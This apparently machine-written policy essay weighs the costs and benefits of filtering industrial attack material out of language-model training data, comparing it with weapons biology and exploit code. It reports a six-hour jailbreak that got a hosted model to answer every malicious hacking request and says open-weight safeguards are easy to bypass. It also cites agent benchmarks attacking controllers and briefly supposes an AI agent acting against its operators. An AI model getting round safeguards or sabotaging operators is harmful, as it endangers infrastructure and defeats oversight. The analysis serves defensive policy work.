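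Less experienced state teams are in a position closer to the criminal's. A government that has never attacked a control system might learn a lot from a model trained on detailed reports of past attacks. But it could also have a few engineers spend a month reading the same reports, which is cheap by the standards of a military programme.

Dragos found that AI mainly saved the Monterrey attacker time and technical effort, and the US agencies also described savings of time and expertise. If AI makes each attack quicker, all three attackers can attack more targets, even if no single attack becomes more sophisticated. A filter that removes a few rare details would not slow this growth in the number of attacks, because attackers can repeat the easy methods at many sites.

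### Offline models and rare details

A filter would help most when an attacker uses an open-weight model offline and needs a detail that is hard to rediscover. An attacker might work offline to avoid leaving records with an AI company or a search engine. Open-weight models are also cheap to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

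The safeguards on hosted models can fail too. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request they tried, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. The method could not have made the model recall a detail it had never learned, so a filter could serve as a second line of defence for hosted models as well.

An attacker who plans to work offline can still download documents in advance, and the important malware analyses and public exploits would fit on a USB stick. The attacker would therefore depend on what the model learned in training mainly when they could not predict which documents they would need.

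This could happen if an attacker sent an AI agent into a plant network with no internet connection. The agent might find a make of controller the attacker had not expected, and would then have only its training and any files sent with it. PLCBench shows that such an agent can sometimes manage without documents about the target, but three of the five models tested never got a reading from two of the controllers. An agent with a filtered model might get stuck at a similar point if the detail it needed appeared only in attack material.

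Some details are also risky for an attacker to rediscover by trial and error. Triton's makers had a controller to practise on and still triggered the shutdown that exposed their malware. Forescout lost a controller to a single bad attempt. On a live safety controller, either kind of mistake would probably alert the operators. A document that explains an unpublished protocol would save an attacker many of these attempts, and would most help someone who can't afford a spare controller. A developer could choose the few protocols that manufacturers have never published and remove everything that explains them, without filtering technical analyses in general.

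A rough calculation shows how much working offline matters. Consider the attacks that would succeed with an unfiltered model. Let *d* be the share of them that depend on a detail found only in attack material. Let *u* be the share of those in which the attacker has no other source for the detail, and let *s* be the share of the remaining cases in which the attacker gives up instead of switching to another harmful attack. The filter then prevents a fraction

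*d* × *u* × *s*

of the attacks. Suppose that *d* is 10% and *s* is 50%, both invented figures. If attackers can search the web, *u* might be 10%, and the filter would prevent 0.5% of the attacks, or 1 in 200. If they work offline and have not prepared well, *u* might be 60%, and the filter would prevent 3%, or about 1 in 33.

Both results are small, but they measure the number of attacks, not the harm. If most of the prevented attacks would have targeted safety controllers, the share of expected harm prevented could be larger than the share of attacks prevented. But state teams are the most able to attack safety controllers, and for them *u* is close to zero. The filter would do the most good against attackers who have the skill to use a rare detail but not the resources to find it themselves.

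That group may also shrink as open-weight models improve. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 reached its goal in 15 of 24 runs on the two controllers where most of the other models failed. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro never got a reading from either. An attacker who had to use a model like DeepSeek's would depend more on having the right document, so a filter could hinder that attacker significantly for a while. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

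The fifth premise is false for most of the attacks that AI has helped with so far, because the models drew mainly on general skills and engineering knowledge. It may hold for an attacker who has no laboratory and relies on an offline model to work with an unpublished protocol. Researchers could safely measure how much filtering would hinder such an attacker by inventing a protocol, writing realistic attack reports about it, and training one model with the reports and one without. They could then run both models in a test like PLCBench and count how many more attempts the one trained without the reports needed.

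## Comparison with weapons biology and ordinary exploit code

Industrial attack material is an unusually favourable target for a filter only if it satisfies the five premises better than weapons-relevant biology and ordinary exploit code do. Weapons-relevant biology is knowledge that would help someone produce or release a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

| Premise | Industrial attack material | Weapons-relevant biology | Ordinary exploit code |
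|---|---|---|---|
| A filter can recognise it | Yes for labelled attack code, poorly for technical analyses | Fairly well, but a thorough filter also removes much harmless biology | Yes for labelled exploits, poorly for security tests and bug reports |
| The harm is severe | Mostly short outages so far, with large blackouts or accidents possible | Millions of deaths in the worst case | Frequent and costly, but mostly repairable |
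| Few defenders would lose much | True for a narrow filter, doubtful for a broad one | Doubtful for a broad filter, because medical researchers use much of the same knowledge | False, because everyday security work depends on it |
| The model stays ignorant | Only of details that appear nowhere else | Best supported, until someone retrains the model or supplies the documents | Barely, because general programming skill makes up for most of the loss |
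| Ignorance holds attackers back | Rarely, mainly offline and with unpublished protocols | Plausible for people without training, but apparently untested | Rarely, because exploits and tools are easy to find |

Industrial attack material is a better candidate for filtering than ordinary exploit code, mainly because fewer defenders need it, but a worse one than weapons biology, because the potential harm is less severe and filtering would keep the knowledge out of the model for less time.

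### Why biology has the worse worst case

An infectious pathogen can spread from person to person, so the harm doesn't stop where the attacker released it. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. Malware can spread too, but it does physical damage only where it reaches suitable equipment. Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers and, as far as anyone knows, damaged a single plant. Even the blackout in the Lloyd's scenario, which cuts power to 93 million people, ends once crews restore the supply.

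Most biological attacks would not cause a pandemic. Toxins do not spread between people, and an attacker may fail to grow a pathogen or keep it alive. The probability of a pandemic is therefore very uncertain, as is the probability of the worst industrial attack. But a pandemic that did 1,000 times as much harm as the worst industrial attack would contribute as much to expected harm at one-thousandth of the probability.

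Attacks on ordinary IT systems are far more common than biological attacks or attacks on industrial control systems, but their damage is usually easier to repair. Some also stop factories, because a plant may be unable to run without its office computers. Ordinary exploit code can therefore cause some of the same outages as industrial attack material, and an attacker can use it without knowing how industrial controllers work.

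### How much of the danger a filter can remove

The best evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models that showed almost no knowledge of the target subject and resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, still solved most of Moonshot's exploit-writing tasks when trained without the security data.

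Industrial attack material falls between the two, because it combines a few rare facts, such as Triton's unpublished protocol, with ordinary programming skill.

Anthropic's more cautious filter had a much weaker effect, which reduces biology's lead. Chen and colleagues also found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They called it an open question how precisely a filter can target harmful information when the same facts have good and bad uses.

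One clear advantage of filtering industrial attack material rather than biology is that there is so little of it. A developer would lose very little by trying a narrow filter, although the small volume also limits the benefit.

### What developers say they filter

OpenAI said that it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", before pretraining an open-weight model released in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. A researcher told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford this kind of filtering but revealed little about it, to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims.

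OpenAI's later documents are vaguer. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The text includes technical documentation, source code, and material from research and patent repositories, so controller manuals and published exploits could easily be included. To remove illegal content, OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers, and digital fingerprints that identify copies of known files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a document on an earlier model's training and safety tests, also mentions classifiers for harmful content and gives sexual material involving minors as an example.

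Anthropic has published an experiment on filtering weapons knowledge out of training data, but this does not commit the company to filtering the training data for its products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, has one sentence on measures against illegal content. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", such as removing duplicates.

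Neither company's EU summary mentions weapons biology, exploit code or industrial attack material. This is only weak evidence that the companies don't filter such material, because the EU form covers illegal content, and a study of Triton is normally legal to publish. The form also has an optional field for other information about data processing, which both companies left empty. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on openness, records that Anthropic declined to give the purpose of each of its data-processing methods because it considers the information proprietary.

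For cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly rely on controlling how people use a model that has the knowledge. According to Anthropic's document *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. A pretraining filter cannot explain the difference between the two models, because they went through the same pretraining. OpenAI said it had a similar aim for GPT-5.6, to make malicious use at scale harder while still letting people do everyday security work.

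Moonshot has the clearest stated policy on removing cyber knowledge from training. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company's aim not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is relative, so the policy allows open-weight models to become better at hacking as the best closed models improve, provided they stay behind them.

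Moonshot described the data it removed only as security-related, which may have included some industrial exploits. No developer appears to have said that it filters industrial attack material specifically. China's draft export controls, which Baptista also describes, cite the danger to critical infrastructure, but they would restrict exports of AI hacking tools rather than the text in a training set.

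### When a filter is worth its cost

The inequality Δ*p* × *H* > *C*, which introduced the five premises, left defenders' losses inside *C*. Counting them separately, and measuring everything over a year, a filter is worth having if

*A* × *s* × *H* > *N* × *v* + *C*.

*A* is the expected number of successful attacks a year that depend on a model's help, *s* is the share of them that the filter prevents, and *H* is the loss per attack. *N* is the number of defenders, and *v* is what each loses in a year because of the filter. *C* now covers only the cost of running the filter and the value of the harmless text it removes, excluding losses already counted in *v*.

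Suppose, with invented figures, that one such attack succeeds every 50 years on average (*A* = 0.02) and does $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that 10,000 defenders each lose $500 a year, perhaps a day's work, and that *C* is zero. The attacks then cost an average of $20 million a year, and the filter costs defenders $5 million a year. It pays only if

*s* > 5 / 20 = 25%.

The previous section's rough calculation of attackers' behaviour, which also used invented inputs, gave only 0.5% for attackers who could search the web and 3% for badly prepared ones working offline. Those were shares of all the attacks that would succeed with an unfiltered model, so the share of model-dependent attacks could be higher. It would have to be about eight times 3% to reach the threshold. At 3%, the filter would prevent $600,000 of damage a year at a cost of $5 million.

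Severity cannot justify a filter that stops nobody, because the left side is zero when *s* is zero. If *s* is small but not zero, a larger loss per attack lowers the threshold in proportion.

| Loss per attack (*H*) | Share the filter must prevent (*s*) |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Can't pay, even if it prevents every attack |
| $1 billion | 25% |
| $10 billion | 2.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.25% |

The last rows probably make the filter look better than it is, because they assume that a $100 billion attack is as likely as a $1 billion one. A more realistic calculation adds to the original example a model-dependent attack that costs $243 billion, as in the Lloyd's scenario, and succeeds once in 10,000 years. This adds $24.3 million to the average yearly loss, bringing it to $44.3 million. The threshold then falls from 25% to about 11%, if the filter prevents the same share of both kinds of attack.

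Damaging generators at dozens of sites is probably a job for a state team, which a filter would hardly hinder. The left side is a sum over different kinds of attack, each with its own *A*, *s* and *H*. If the filter prevents none of the disasters, they add nothing to the sum, and the filter still has to stop 25% of the ordinary attacks. People who use the worst case to argue for a filter therefore need evidence that it would hinder the attackers capable of causing such damage.

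A narrow filter that removes only recognisable attack code would barely affect most defenders, so *v* might be $20 instead of $500. Their total loss would then be $200,000 a year, and the threshold would drop to 1%, which lies between the two estimates of what a filter could prevent. The filter might be worthwhile for an open-weight model that people use offline, but not for a hosted model with web search.

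With defenders' losses this low, *C* matters as well. O'Brien and colleagues' filter ran on 80 processors for about a day and a half, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 18 times as many as each of O'Brien and colleagues' models, so filtering a training set of that size might cost around $160,000. One such run a year would raise the threshold from 1% to 1.8%. A developer that already filters for biology could add an industrial classifier more cheaply, because it has to scan the documents anyway.

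Attackers can also switch to a different model. In Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash did better than the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, so someone who found Kimi unhelpful could have used DeepSeek's model instead. A filter that only one developer uses may prevent almost nothing, even if the missing knowledge matters. If five developers each spent $160,000 a year on it, the threshold would be 5%. They could spend less by sharing a list of documents to remove, but if the list leaked, attackers could use it to find the material.

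The same arithmetic applies to weapons biology and ordinary exploit code. Suppose that each filter prevents 3% of model-dependent attacks and costs each defender or researcher $500 a year, and that *C* is zero. The table shows the average yearly loss from those attacks at which each filter would break even. The numbers of people affected are again invented.

| Subject | People affected | Their yearly loss | Attack losses needed for the filter to pay |
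|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial attack material | 10,000 | $5 million | $167 million a year |
| Weapons-relevant biology | 1 million | $500 million | $16.7 billion a year |
| Ordinary exploit code | 3 million | $1.5 billion | $50 billion a year |

One $1 billion attack every six years would be enough to justify filtering industrial material. Filtering biology would require a 1-in-600 chance each year of a $10 trillion pandemic. The debate about biological risk is mainly about whether that is plausible, and people who think it is will find the case for filtering biology stronger despite its higher cost. Assuming 3% for every subject also overstates the benefit of filtering exploit code, since Moonshot's test suggests that a filter has little effect on a model's skill at writing exploits.

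### The case for excluding narrow hazardous fields

People who favour excluding dangerous subjects from training argue that most users never need them. Removing a narrow, fairly self-contained subject should do little damage to a model's other abilities, and the few people with a legitimate need can use a specialised model. Filtering also limits the harm if someone steals the weights, because the thief doesn't get the missing details.

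Some supporters would accept a small but certain cost for a lower chance of disaster, even if the estimated benefit is uncertain. But an industrial filter as broad as O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter would discard most discussion of industrial security along with the attack code, which would put *v* far above $20.

Chen and colleagues suggested that developers could also filter out research papers that explain how an AI system might deceive people or sabotage their work, making the resulting model less capable of doing so and perhaps less inclined to. Supporters of filtering could apply the same reasoning to industrial attack material, because removing it would mean that an AI agent acting against its operators' wishes knew a little less about damaging a plant. But such an agent would still be in the same position as any attacker with good programming skills and a set of manuals.

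De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, thinks restrictions should be the exception, and should target specific high-risk abilities that testing has demonstrated, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, rather than whole models. He finds it unsurprising that a general model can help with attacks if its training set contains literature on them. This supports filtering, and a filter for industrial attack code is narrow. But by his standard, a developer would first have to show that the model has a dangerous ability, and it would make sense to check that the ability comes from the text being filtered. Nobody has shown this for industrial attacks.

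### The case against restricting cyber knowledge

Opponents of filtering argue that attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, and that attackers have more ways to get it. De Gregorio lists several defensive uses of AI, including detecting intrusions and finding flaws before attackers exploit them. He notes that these systems need large amounts of high-quality training data, and wants policymakers to encourage specialised datasets for them. A broad filter would undermine this aim by removing analyses of real attacks from the training data of the general models that many defenders use.

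Moonshot argued that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Industrial plants have many such systems. Moonshot made this argument for a model from which it had already removed security data, so it evidently thought the filtered version would still be useful to defenders. The filtered model still writes exploits well, so it is probably still useful to both defenders and attackers.

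Filtering could also create new weaknesses, because a model that has never read about security flaws may write software that contains them, and many people use AI-written code without having a specialist check it. Supporters of filtering reply that programmers need to know common mistakes and how to avoid them, and a filter can keep that material. Programmers have little use for working exploits for old flaws or for tricks that defeat an operating system's built-in protections. This reply is convincing for a narrow filter but less so for a broad one, because explanations of a common mistake often include an example of how someone exploited it.

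The formula can include this harm to defence. Suppose that, in the original example, weaker defences allow one extra $1 billion attack every 200 years. That adds an average of $5 million a year, which doubles the cost of the filter and raises the threshold from 25% to 50%. So a very small loss of defensive skill can cancel the filter's benefit if that skill protects enough equipment.

A separate objection applies only to hosted models. A hosted model with web search can look up whatever the filter removed, so its developer needs safeguards that detect and block harmful requests anyway. If those safeguards work, the filter adds little. If they fail, the model can still find the documents online, so the filter matters only for details that a search does not turn up. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a narrow filter is easier to justify there, especially if other developers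 of strong open-weight models adopt it too.
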